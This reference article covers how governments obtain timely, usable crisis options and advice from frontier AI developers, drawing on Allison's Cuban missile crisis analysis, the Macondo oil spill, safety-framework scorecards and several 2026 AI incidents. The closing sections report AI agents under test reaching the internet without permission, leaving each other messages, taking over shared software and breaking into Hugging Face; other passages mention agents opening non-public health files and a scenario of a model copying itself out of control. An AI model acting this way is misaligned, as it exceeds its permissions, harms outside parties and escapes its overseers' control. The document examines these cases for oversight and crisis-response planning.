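# How governments obtain usable decision options and advice from frontier AI developers in crises

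## What officials need in a crisis and why organisations offer what they have prepared

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and operate the most capable AI models. Governments buy from these companies, regulate them to varying degrees, and rely on them for much of what they know about how the models behave. This reliance matters most in a crisis, when there is a serious threat, little time to decide and high uncertainty. An official may have a few hours to make a decision that depends on how one particular model works, while the people who understand that model work for a private company.

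A principal is the official who must make a decision and relies on others for information and options, such as a minister, a military commander or the head of a national cyber agency. Principals need facts from a developer, including which model caused the incident, who had access to it and whether it is still running. They also need forecasts of how likely an event is by a given date. A decision option is a course of action specified well enough for a principal to order it, such as "At 18:00, block the model's coding tools for every account outside the attached list; about 4,000 businesses lose service; review at noon tomorrow." An option that only says "Restrict the model" is too vague. Deployment advice is a developer's guidance on whether, where and under what conditions officials should use a model. For example, a developer might warn that a model summarises intercepted messages well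 but invents details when the messages are in dialect.

Some crises are caused by AI systems. An AI agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps with little supervision, might break into computers that nobody told it to touch, or criminals might use a model to attack a power company. The developer then has the dangerous system, most of the knowledge about it and most of the remedies, but also faces the lawsuits. Other crises, such as wars and epidemics, start elsewhere, and officials want AI to help them cope. The developer is then a supplier, and officials need a model that is good enough for the job and a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do, that permits it. The missile defence dispute, described under military use, was about permission.

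Officials should distrust different things depending on the developer's role in the crisis. A developer whose product has done damage has reasons to play the damage down. A developer supplying a model for the response may oversell it, or may hold back a model that would have helped. A developer can have both roles in one emergency, as when hackers use its model to attack a government that wants the same model for its own defenders.

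### Five tests and a time budget

A developer's answer can be true, careful and of no use to the person who asked. Five questions help to locate the trouble.

- Is it in time? A developer's security team works out exactly how criminals are turning its model on hospital networks and sends the analysis on Thursday. The hospitals went down on Tuesday.
- Is it feasible? A developer advises officials to recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Thousands of copies already sit on other people's machines.
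- Is it explicit about consequences and confidence? "Tighter filters should reduce misuse" leaves out how much misuse, how many legitimate users would lose access, and how sure the developer is.
- Is it comparable with the alternatives? One team reports the share of attacks that a filter would stop. Another reports the revenue that a shutdown would cost. The principal has two numbers and no way to rank the two measures.
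- Is it revisable? A developer proposes to close every account in a region, but names no sign that would show the step to be a mistake and has no procedure for reopening the accounts.

The first question has some arithmetic behind it. Between the start of an incident and the end of the response, someone must notice the trouble and tell the principal, the developer must produce an answer, the principal must decide, and somebody must carry the decision out. All of that has to fit into the time before harm occurs:

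notice + answer + decision + execution ≤ time to harm

Suppose attackers will reach a payments system 48 hours after they get hold of a model. The developer takes 20 hours to notice and report this, then 22 hours to prepare an answer. The principal takes 5 hours to decide, and engineers take 7 to put a restriction in place. The restriction takes effect after 54 hours, six hours too late. Even if the principal decided instantly, it would be an hour late. If the developer had drafted and rehearsed the restriction beforehand and could answer in 6 hours, it would take effect after 38 hours, ten hours before the attackers reach the system.

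The five usability tests and the time budget were created for this reference, and both are simplifications. The stages can overlap, since engineers may prepare a step before anyone has approved it, and harm seldom occurs all at once. The right-hand side of the inequality is also an estimate, often a poor one, so a plan that only just fits the budget cannot be relied on to finish in time.

### Choosing from what is already on the shelf

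In the example, the largest saving came from work the developer had done before the crisis. The best-known argument that this is generally true concerns the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, compared three ways of explaining what governments do in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968). He published the argument as a journal article in 1969 and expanded it into the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971.

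Most analysts, he observed, explain a government's act as the choice of a single rational mind, in the way that someone watching chess moves on a screen would assume one player with a plan. But after several games the watcher might begin to suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving the pieces, each according to its own standing procedures. This second picture is Allison's organisational process model. (His third model treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials, and matters less for present purposes.)

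The model is based on the organisational routine, a standing procedure for handling a recurring task. Routines let large numbers of ordinary people do complicated things together, reliably and without much thought. Organisations rehearse clusters of routines, which Allison calls programs, for tasks such as fighting an enemy unit or answering an embassy's cable. An organisation's list of programs, its repertoire, is always short. The programs suit the standard scenarios the organisation has prepared for, and nobody can change them much during an emergency.

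Organisational routines constrain leaders at three points. They determine what reaches leaders as a problem, and with what information. They fix the effective options, which Allison describes as "the range of buttons that leaders can push". They also determine how a chosen option is carried out on the ground. Leaders keep a real choice throughout, because they decide which organisation runs which program and where, but they cannot order a program that does not exist. Allison's starkest example is Tsar Nicholas II in 1914. A partial mobilisation might have been the prudent course, but the army could not carry one out because it had planned only for full mobilisation or none at all.

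In the Cuban missile crisis, organisational routines first affected how much notice officials had. An American agent saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but agents' reports typically took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On 4 October officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba. It did not fly until 14 October, after the State Department had pressed to use drones instead because they were less risky, and the Air Force and the CIA had fought over whose pilots should go. President Kennedy later thought that if the photographs had come a week later, his government would probably have chosen less prudently.

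Kennedy and the small group of advisers known as the ExCom soon narrowed their options to a blockade and an air strike. Most of the group, including Kennedy, at first preferred a "surgical" strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, which started from an existing plan for massive military action against Cuba, written for contingencies such as a Soviet seizure of Berlin. To guarantee success, its planners called for heavy bombing of all the missile sites, the storage depots, the airports and, in deference to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The attack would have taken at least 500 sorties. The ExCom's members were repeatedly bewildered by the number of aircraft and the likely casualties, but nobody in the first week worked out the smaller strike they had asked about.

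One reason was that American manuals classed the Soviet missiles as mobile, so an attack would have to bomb a wide area in case they had moved. On Sunday 21 October Kennedy summoned the Air Force's experts and asked again about a surgical strike. General Walter Sweeney, who commanded the tactical air forces, repeated that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness. According to Allison, this was false. A closer look in the second week showed that a crew would need six days to move and reassemble a missile. The analysts reclassified the missiles as "movable", and planners drew up detailed plans for a surgical strike, which became an option for the end of that week, after Kennedy had announced the blockade on Monday 22 October.

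The Air Force's plan was feasible and specific and came with a figure for confidence, so it would have done fairly well on most of the five tests. But it answered a different question from the one the principal had asked. The surgical strike, which did answer his question, failed the first test by about a week.

This story may be weak evidence. By Allison's own account, the choice of the blockade depended on a moral objection as well as on the estimate. Several advisers thought it would be wrong for the United States to carry out its own Pearl Harbor. That objection would also have applied to a surgical strike, so a correct estimate might not have changed the decision. Allison also relied on the public record and on interviews with participants, who had reputations to protect, and he presented his cases as a way to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

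### What the critics leave standing

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, objected that explanations of this kind overlook the president. A president appoints the heads of the agencies, decides whom to listen to, and can interfere with any routine he cares about. When an agency gets its own way, it is usually because the president was attending to something else. Krasner also worried that if bureaucratic routines determine outcomes, voters cannot hold anyone responsible and leaders have a ready excuse for their failures.

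The air strike partly supports this objection and partly counts against it. Kennedy gave the matter his attention and questioned the general in person, but still received the wrong answer. Further work produced the missing option within days, so the Air Force's routines were less rigid than a careless reading of Allison might suggest. Attention from leaders can redirect an organisation, but this takes time.

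Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992) made a more technical criticism in *Rethinking Allison's Models*. They examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that the models "require substantial reformulation". Against the organisational model, they argued that routines alone do not make behaviour rigid and predictable. A chess program follows fixed rules but plays games that its programmers could not have foreseen. An organisation with many routines, and some skill at combining them, may respond more flexibly than any individual could. Allison and Philip Zelikow revised the book in 1999, but Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the old edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

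A narrower claim still holds. When time is short, a principal can choose only among the things that organisations already know how to do and whatever they can adapt before the deadline. This would hold even if presidents were strong and routines flexible. A larger stock of routines widens the choice, as Bendor and Hammond would expect, and so does a longer deadline. The claim also suggests examining, in other cases, how long an organisation takes to add an option it did not have when the crisis began.

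### The Macondo well

Allison studied government departments, but a private firm with money and expert staff might invent options much faster than an air force redraws a plan. The 2010 BP oil spill lets us test the claim on such a firm. On 20 April, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil escaped from the wellhead, 5,000 feet below the surface, until 15 July.

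*Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that relies heavily on confidential interviews, describes how little was ready. BP had two established techniques for a deepwater blowout. It could try to close the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of the well, or drill a relief well and plug the Macondo well from below. The valves did not seal. For nearly ten days engineers misdirected part of that effort because Transocean, the rig's owner, had rearranged the plumbing without properly recording it. Relief wells work, but BP's chief operating officer for exploration, Doug Suttles, expected one to take about 100 days, and it finished the job on day 152.

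BP had to make everything else as it went along. *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts*, by three petroleum engineers at Louisiana State University (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, 2011), covers four of the attempts in order: a containment dome to catch the oil, a "top kill" that forced heavy drilling mud down the well, a capping stack that closed it, and a "static kill" with mud once the oil had stopped moving. BP spent freely on this work. A contractor told the commission's staff that one BP team bought a machine shop when it needed a part made there and could not jump the queue.

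The record supports the narrower claim rather well. BP did extend its repertoire, and the fastest additions were adaptations. It had a dome ready for the deep sea in about ten days because it already owned several, which it had used on shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. The capping stack took longer. BP's engineers discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the blowout but did not install one until 12 July, twelve weeks after the blowout. Engineering accounts for only part of that delay, because BP also feared damaging the well further.

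#### Who knew what

The industry had almost all the technical knowledge. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had at most four or five people in Houston to oversee BP's work. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Another estimated that BP and the wider industry had ten times the agency's expertise. When senior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the effort, both said they would hire a major oil company. So MMS checked BP's procedures for hazards and for compliance with its own rules, but did not propose alternatives or judge whether an operation was likely to work.

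An official in that position depends on the firm to estimate whether its options will work as well as to supply them, and BP's estimates were poor. Suttles later recalled that BP's engineers gave the dome a 50 per cent chance at best, but BP's presentation to the leadership of the Department of the Interior rated its chances "Medium/High". Experts elsewhere in the industry thought the dome would very probably fail because gas from the well would freeze with seawater into a slush and block the opening. This happened on 7 May, before the dome was in place. The top kill also failed at the end of the month. BP's chief executive had publicly put its chances at 60 to 70 per cent, while an MMS employee who worked on it thought them below half and one of BP's own contractors called them "tiny".

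#### The flow estimates

Whether the top kill could work depended on how much oil was flowing from the well, and the official figures for that flow were wrong for weeks. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, another draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces those figures.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, barrels a day | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | up to 1,000 | apparently BP, with no supporting documents |
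| 28 April | 5,000 | a one-page note by a government scientist |
| 27 May | 12,000–25,000 | a new technical group's collection of lower bounds |
| 10 June | 20,000–40,000 | the same group |
| 15 June | 35,000–60,000 | the group together with the Energy Secretary's team |

The government later estimated that the flow in early May was about 60,000 barrels a day. The figure of 5,000, which stood for a month, came from a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) who had looked at the oil leaving the broken pipe. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil, which together give about 5,000 barrels a day. His note said the speed could be anything from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, and the highest speed would double the estimate. He also left out a second leak. He called the estimate very rough and sent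 it, unasked, to warn officials that 1,000 barrels a day was far too low, but they adopted it as the official number.

Outsiders did better as soon as they had data. On 12 May BP released thirty seconds of video. Within a day three academics had used it to estimate the flow from the main leak alone. Their estimates ranged from 10,000 to 50,000 barrels a day, assuming half the flow was oil. BP responded that nobody could estimate the flow accurately.

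The low flow estimates probably harmed the work at the wellhead. Officials who worked on the spill insisted that the estimates did no harm because they had scaled their effort to an unpublished worst case, and they may be right about the ships and booms on the surface. But engineers from the national laboratories modelled the top kill at 5,000 barrels a day, and a BP vice-president told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the method was unlikely to succeed above 15,000. On the day the top kill began, a BP engineer gave a senior official a limit of 13,000. The official answered that a new estimate was about to appear with a lower bound of 12,000 to 25,000, but they went ahead.

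#### How the government came to check BP's options

On 10 May President Obama told his Energy Secretary, the physicist Steven Chu, to assemble a team of scientists to work with BP. Few of them knew much about deepwater wells, and they had no formal place in the chain of command. The laboratories' engineers worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's Houston headquarters and the regulators on the third. One MMS employee went more than two months without meeting the engineers. BP answered questions but volunteered little, so officials had to know what to ask for.

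Things changed on the night of 28 May, when a regional director of MMS and a Coast Guard admiral walked into a closed meeting where BP's teams were working out why the top kill had failed. The two officials declared that they had a right to be there, which seems to have surprised BP's staff. In June the Coast Guard required BP to submit each containment decision for review before acting on it, and the scientists began to press BP on worst cases. BP's vice-president of engineering complained that the scientists slowed the work. He had a point in at least one instance, when three laboratories spent days interpreting a pressure gauge that was probably clogged with ice. But the staff paper on the flow estimates credits readings from what seems to be the same gauge with the first accurate flow figure. The two papers do not reconcile these accounts.

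The checking proved useful in July, when BP was ready to close the capping stack. A damaged well, once shut at the top, might leak sideways into the rock and then up through the sea floor, where no one could contain it. Government scientists and BP agreed in advance how to interpret the pressure readings. Below 6,000 pounds per square inch, BP would reopen the well within six hours. Above 7,500, the test could run for 48 hours. A reading between the two was ambiguous, and the test could run for 24 hours.

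BP closed the stack on the afternoon of 15 July. The first pressure readings were just over 6,600 and rising slowly. Chu's advisers agreed that the well was leaking and that BP should reopen it. Then Admiral Kevin Cook reminded the principals that they had foreseen a reading in this range and had agreed to wait. They waited, and overnight Paul Hsieh, a government hydrologist in California, built a model of the oil reservoir from a colleague's mobile-phone picture of the pressure curve. He showed that a partly emptied reservoir would give the same reading without any large leak, and the well stayed shut. By the five tests, closing the stack was the best option of the whole effort, since it came with consequences, thresholds and a way back. Because the principals had agreed beforehand to wait, Hsieh had the night he needed to produce the decisive analysis.

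### From an oil company to an AI developer

Much of this carries over to crises that AI systems cause. The developer has the records and the people who can read them, and officials cannot ask for a record they do not know exists. Most other people with the right expertise work for competitors. The government got useful warnings from Exxon and Shell when it consulted them about Macondo. But BP thought its rivals had a conflict of interest, and the rivals worried about their legal exposure and rarely saw non-public data. Like BP, a developer will also tend to offer what its existing routines for testing, legal review, security and release can produce.

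The timing in an AI crisis is different from Macondo. Chu's team needed weeks to learn enough to be useful, and had them because the oil flowed for 87 days. An attack through a computer network may be over in a weekend. But a developer can cut off a model on its own servers far more quickly than anyone can cap a well a mile under water, and can usually restore it afterwards. Execution therefore takes up less of the time budget, and most of the delay comes from notice, answer and decision. This holds only for models under the developer's control. With an open-weight model, every copy would have to be shut down separately.

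Officials may also lack the authority over an AI developer that the government had over BP, depending on the country and the statute. BP needed no government approval for its first emergency attempts on the valves, but a Coast Guard admiral gave the final go-ahead for the later operations at the well. Even with that power, the government did not begin to question the substance of BP's plans until late May. BP and the government also both wanted to stop the oil. Macondo is therefore no guide to cases where officials want to use a model in a war and its developer objects, because the two sides disagree about the aim itself.

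## How an AI developer produces an answer for a government

Suppose a national cyber agency learns that criminals are using a developer's model to map the networks of water companies. The agency asks the developer which accounts the criminals are using, whether the model could get them into the pump controls, and what the developer could stop by tonight. Much of what happens next inside the company is undocumented. What is on record comes largely from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out which model capabilities trigger which precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve of these policies and quotes passages that show who decides what.

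### The route through the company

We can only guess who would receive the question. The agency might call a sales contact, the security team or the staff who deal with governments. One standing channel is on record. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda giving direct access to their models to the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's body for testing advanced models. The memoranda cover risk assessments, but the people who handle them might also pass on an emergency question if the agency thinks to call them.

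It is also unclear who would be responsible for answering the request. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether each major risk had a named owner, giving Microsoft 75 per cent, Anthropic 50, OpenAI 10 and Google DeepMind 0. None of the twelve companies has an established central office that coordinates all its work on AI risk. The agency's request would therefore probably be split up. Misuse investigators would look for the accounts, testers would judge what the model could do to a pump, and engineers would work out what they could switch off. Somebody would then have to combine their answers. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in ordinary times. Many of its safety goals require departments to coordinate across reporting lines, and it publishes the goals partly to force them to do so.

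These teams would start from the evidence they already had, chiefly test results and monitoring records. Developers have fast routines for some alarms. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's staff receive an alert when an AI agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI judged that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but has concentrated more on testing whether the monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. Staff who follow the 30-minute rule would still have to work out what to tell a ministry.

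The best-documented reviews are the technical and executive ones, which were designed for decisions about developing and releasing models. At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, which are technical measures, such as refusals and filters, that limit what the model will do. Both reports go to a Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders, though the leaders can decide without it. A committee of the board can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, similar reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request external reviews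 of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

Legal review is documented at two of the other companies. Amazon reports any test result above its danger threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. G42, an Emirati company, has its general counsel on the board that governs its frontier AI. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lawyers would probably also read an answer to the cyber agency, security staff would probably check whether it could help the attackers, and the communications department would probably want to see it in case it leaked. How long these reviews would take is unknown. A plain fact, such as the number of accounts closed, would probably be released faster than an estimate of what the model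 could do to a pump, because more people can object to an estimate.

### What the safety frameworks produce

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with a capability threshold (a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger precautions), decide whether to proceed, and publish some of their reasoning. Much of what they publish appears in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

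Anthropic has gone furthest beyond the system card. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses another if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it describes its models' abilities, the ways they might do harm, the precautions in force and the overall level of risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It removes some sensitive details and aims to have outsiders review the reports. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as firm commitments.

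OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. For major deployments, it promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities when a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels and poses a material risk to public safety. When Stelling and colleagues assessed its framework, however, it had not committed to publishing the test results.

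Developers mostly schedule tests around their own work. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for tying its tests to both fixed intervals and increases in computing power. Microsoft promised to test at least every six months. For testing frequency, OpenAI scored 0 and Google DeepMind scored 10. Companies also miss their own deadlines. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. The policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a government contingency plan that relies on one clause may be out of date within weeks.

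| What a principal might ask | Nearest existing product | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could this model help someone make a biological weapon? | Test results and a threshold decision | How likely anyone is to succeed. None of the twelve companies publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios |
| Will the safeguards hold? | System card or Risk Report | Proof. None of the twelve shows that its safeguards against misuse meet its own thresholds |
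| Who is using the model in this attack? | None; the answer is in internal records | The accounts, the times and whether the activity has stopped |
| What can we order today, and at what cost? | None for most threats | The steps, the time they take and the customers who lose service |
| Can our hospitals rely on the model this week? | The system card's account of abilities and limits | How well it works on the hospitals' own records |

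The cyber agency would find some help with its question about the pumps and almost none with the other two. This fits Allison's account of organisations. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, because they expect to make that decision repeatedly.

Anthropic has promised something closer to a decision option for one kind of threat. For models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Officials would then have advice before an emergency, but they could order the recommended measures at short notice only if the recommendations were specific enough.

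Some of these documents will also reach officials through the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, notes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. The next section covers the reporting deadlines in those laws.

### Two studies of information sharing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They judged only the text of the companies' frameworks and marked down phrases such as "we may consider". One criterion was whether a company shares information with its peers and with governments. Anthropic scored 90 per cent because it had promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than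 its baseline protections, and to share worrying findings about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with bodies such as AI safety institutes. OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it mentioned working with government without specifying what it would share.

Wang and colleagues assessed what 16 companies had done after signing the voluntary commitments that the White House launched in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers separately scored every company using only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. To meet the indicator for sharing information with government, a company had to provide information beyond what it told the public. Selling to agencies, testifying before Congress and answering investigators did not count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic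 passed, because of their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute.

| Company | Promises to share with peers and government (Stelling and colleagues) | Procedures for escalating incidents (Stelling and colleagues) | Shares non-public information with government (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| G42 | 90% | 50% | Not scored |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% | No evidence |
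| Google / Google DeepMind | 50% | 0% | No evidence |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 75% | No evidence |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | No evidence |
| xAI | 25% | 50% | Not scored |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | No evidence |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 10% | 0% | No evidence |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | Not scored |
| Magic | 0% | 25% | Not scored |

The other eight companies that failed Wang and colleagues' test were Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

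OpenAI ranks near the bottom of one ranking and shares the top of the other. These results are compatible because a company can give a public body access to its models without promising anything in its framework. A low score may also mean only that outsiders cannot see what a company does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that firms sometimes lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with a government, and may have good security reasons for not disclosing it. Two of the high scores should also be read with caution, because Anthropic's 90 is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.

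The incidents column may be more useful in a crisis. NVIDIA scores highest there because the company promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. But neither study measured how quickly developers answered governments or whether officials found the answers useful, so a high score is weak evidence that the cyber agency would hear back by tonight.

### When prevention fails

The low scores for incident procedures fit a wider criticism by Mengesha (2026), who argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers write their frameworks as if prevention will succeed. Even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time will eventually fail in a complicated society, and then several organisations have to act together. A developer, a cloud company, a regulator and a water company each control part of the response. Unless they have compared plans, they will have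 their most important conversations for the first time during the emergency, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

Mengesha gives examples of problems that existing frameworks do not cover, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the situation is. The paper also explains why companies might leave these gaps. A company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while the benefit is spread across society. Vague plans also give managers more room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies would record what they would do in given scenarios and with what resources.

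A developer could reply that it has prepared for failure. Mengesha credits the main developers with clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and required documents. Anthropic had committed to developing procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. OpenAI's 30-minute rule shows that some operational routines exist outside the frameworks. The developer might add that publishing a detailed response plan would help attackers get round it.

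This is a good reply to the charge that developers have prepared nothing, but it mostly doesn't address the complaint about coordination, because a water regulator cannot plan around a procedure it has never seen. Secrecy is a weaker excuse than it seems, since the proposed registry could restrict access to the companies' plans. Mengesha also lists firm promises to halt or withhold deployment among the strengths of existing policies, but that part of the reply weakened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. On the other side, the case that companies underinvest in emergency response rests on economic theory and comparisons with other fields, including experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was. Mengesha does not measure what any developer spends on emergencies.

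### What might bend an answer

A developer's interests could change what it tells a government and when. There is decent evidence that these interests exist, but much less about how they affect an answer in a crisis.

*Liability.* California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal claims. Lawyers might therefore strip estimates and admissions from an emergency answer. This is conjecture, although BP's rivals had similar worries during the Macondo spill.

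*Competition.* Anthropic states in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) likewise reports executives and researchers asking governments and rivals to impose restraint across the field. In a crisis, a developer might then prefer a restriction on all developers to one on its own model. This advice could be sincere, but an industry-wide restriction would take longer to carry out. Rivalry could also bias the answer when an official asks one company about another's model. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expressed disdain for his counterpart at OpenAI, Sam Altman, after OpenAI announced a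 deal with the Pentagon.

*Secrecy and clearances.* Anthropic removes details of its training methods and of some organisations it works with from its Risk Reports. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0 for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though this does not show that any of them has altered a report. The effect of security clearances is conjecture. If the agency's question contains secret intelligence, only cleared staff can see it, and the engineer who knows the model best may not be cleared. The agency might then remove the secret details and get a less specific answer.

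*Revenue.* In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, Anthropic possibly as early as mid-October at a valuation near $2 trillion. Bad news in the week of a listing would be expensive, so a developer might delay disclosing it. But a listing also brings some disclosure. *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" as a major risk factor and devotes nearly a third of its length to the subject. Such warnings are written for investors and would not help the cyber agency find an account.

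### What developers rehearse

Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report of 9 October. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Some insiders expect a major event within a year. In one version, a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests, and in another, a criminal finds a new way to misuse a model already on the market.

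OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Other outlets carried the story, including NDTV and Digital Trends, in *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, but they relied on Axios, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Axios had described a hacker who used AI tools in a campaign against South Korean financial firms, but Digital Trends misreported the hacker as "rogue AI agents".

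The planning includes tests of worst-case scenarios, but Axios reports that it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies see no chance of regulation passing now and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly against AI, with proposals ranging from a compulsory kill switch to a ban on superintelligence.

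It is normal for a company to prepare for public anger, and legislators will need people who can explain the technology to them. But if organisations offer what they have rehearsed, as Allison argued, a developer may have its briefing for Congress ready well before its answer to the cyber agency. The briefing is also likely to reflect the laws the company would like. Axios mentions no exercise in which government officials took part or anyone timed a developer's answers to them.

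## How officials learn what happened in an AI incident

The first step in the time budget is notifying officials, and three incidents that came to light in 2026 have enough known dates to show how long this can take. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Agents that Anthropic was testing sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

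Before officials can understand an AI incident well enough to act on it, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to a particular model and work out what the model did. Somebody also has to tell the victim, the government and the public. These steps can happen in almost any order. In the Hugging Face case, the public heard about the attack before the developer knew that its agents were responsible.

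### Hugging Face

OpenAI published its own chronology in a technical report on 26 August. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to evidence that agents had taken over a piece of shared software. OpenAI took the software offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems.

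Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. That is fair, though easier to see in hindsight. A company that tests hacking ability expects odd activity during the tests, so responders who see an alert have to decide whether the activity is part of the test or has spread outside it. Officials could not make any decisions at this stage because they did not know about the episodes.

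Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), it announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack, and that it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Officials could then find out which agencies used the service and tell them to replace their passwords and keys, but they could not ask a developer to stop the attacker, because nobody knew whose model it was. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face had not established whether the attackers were using a model on a company's servers or an open-weight model. A principal needs to know this early, because it determines whether any developer can cut the attacker off.

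OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later agents set off an alarm inside OpenAI's own network, and about five and a half hours after that responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials while responding to the attack. Each company had part of the evidence, because Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

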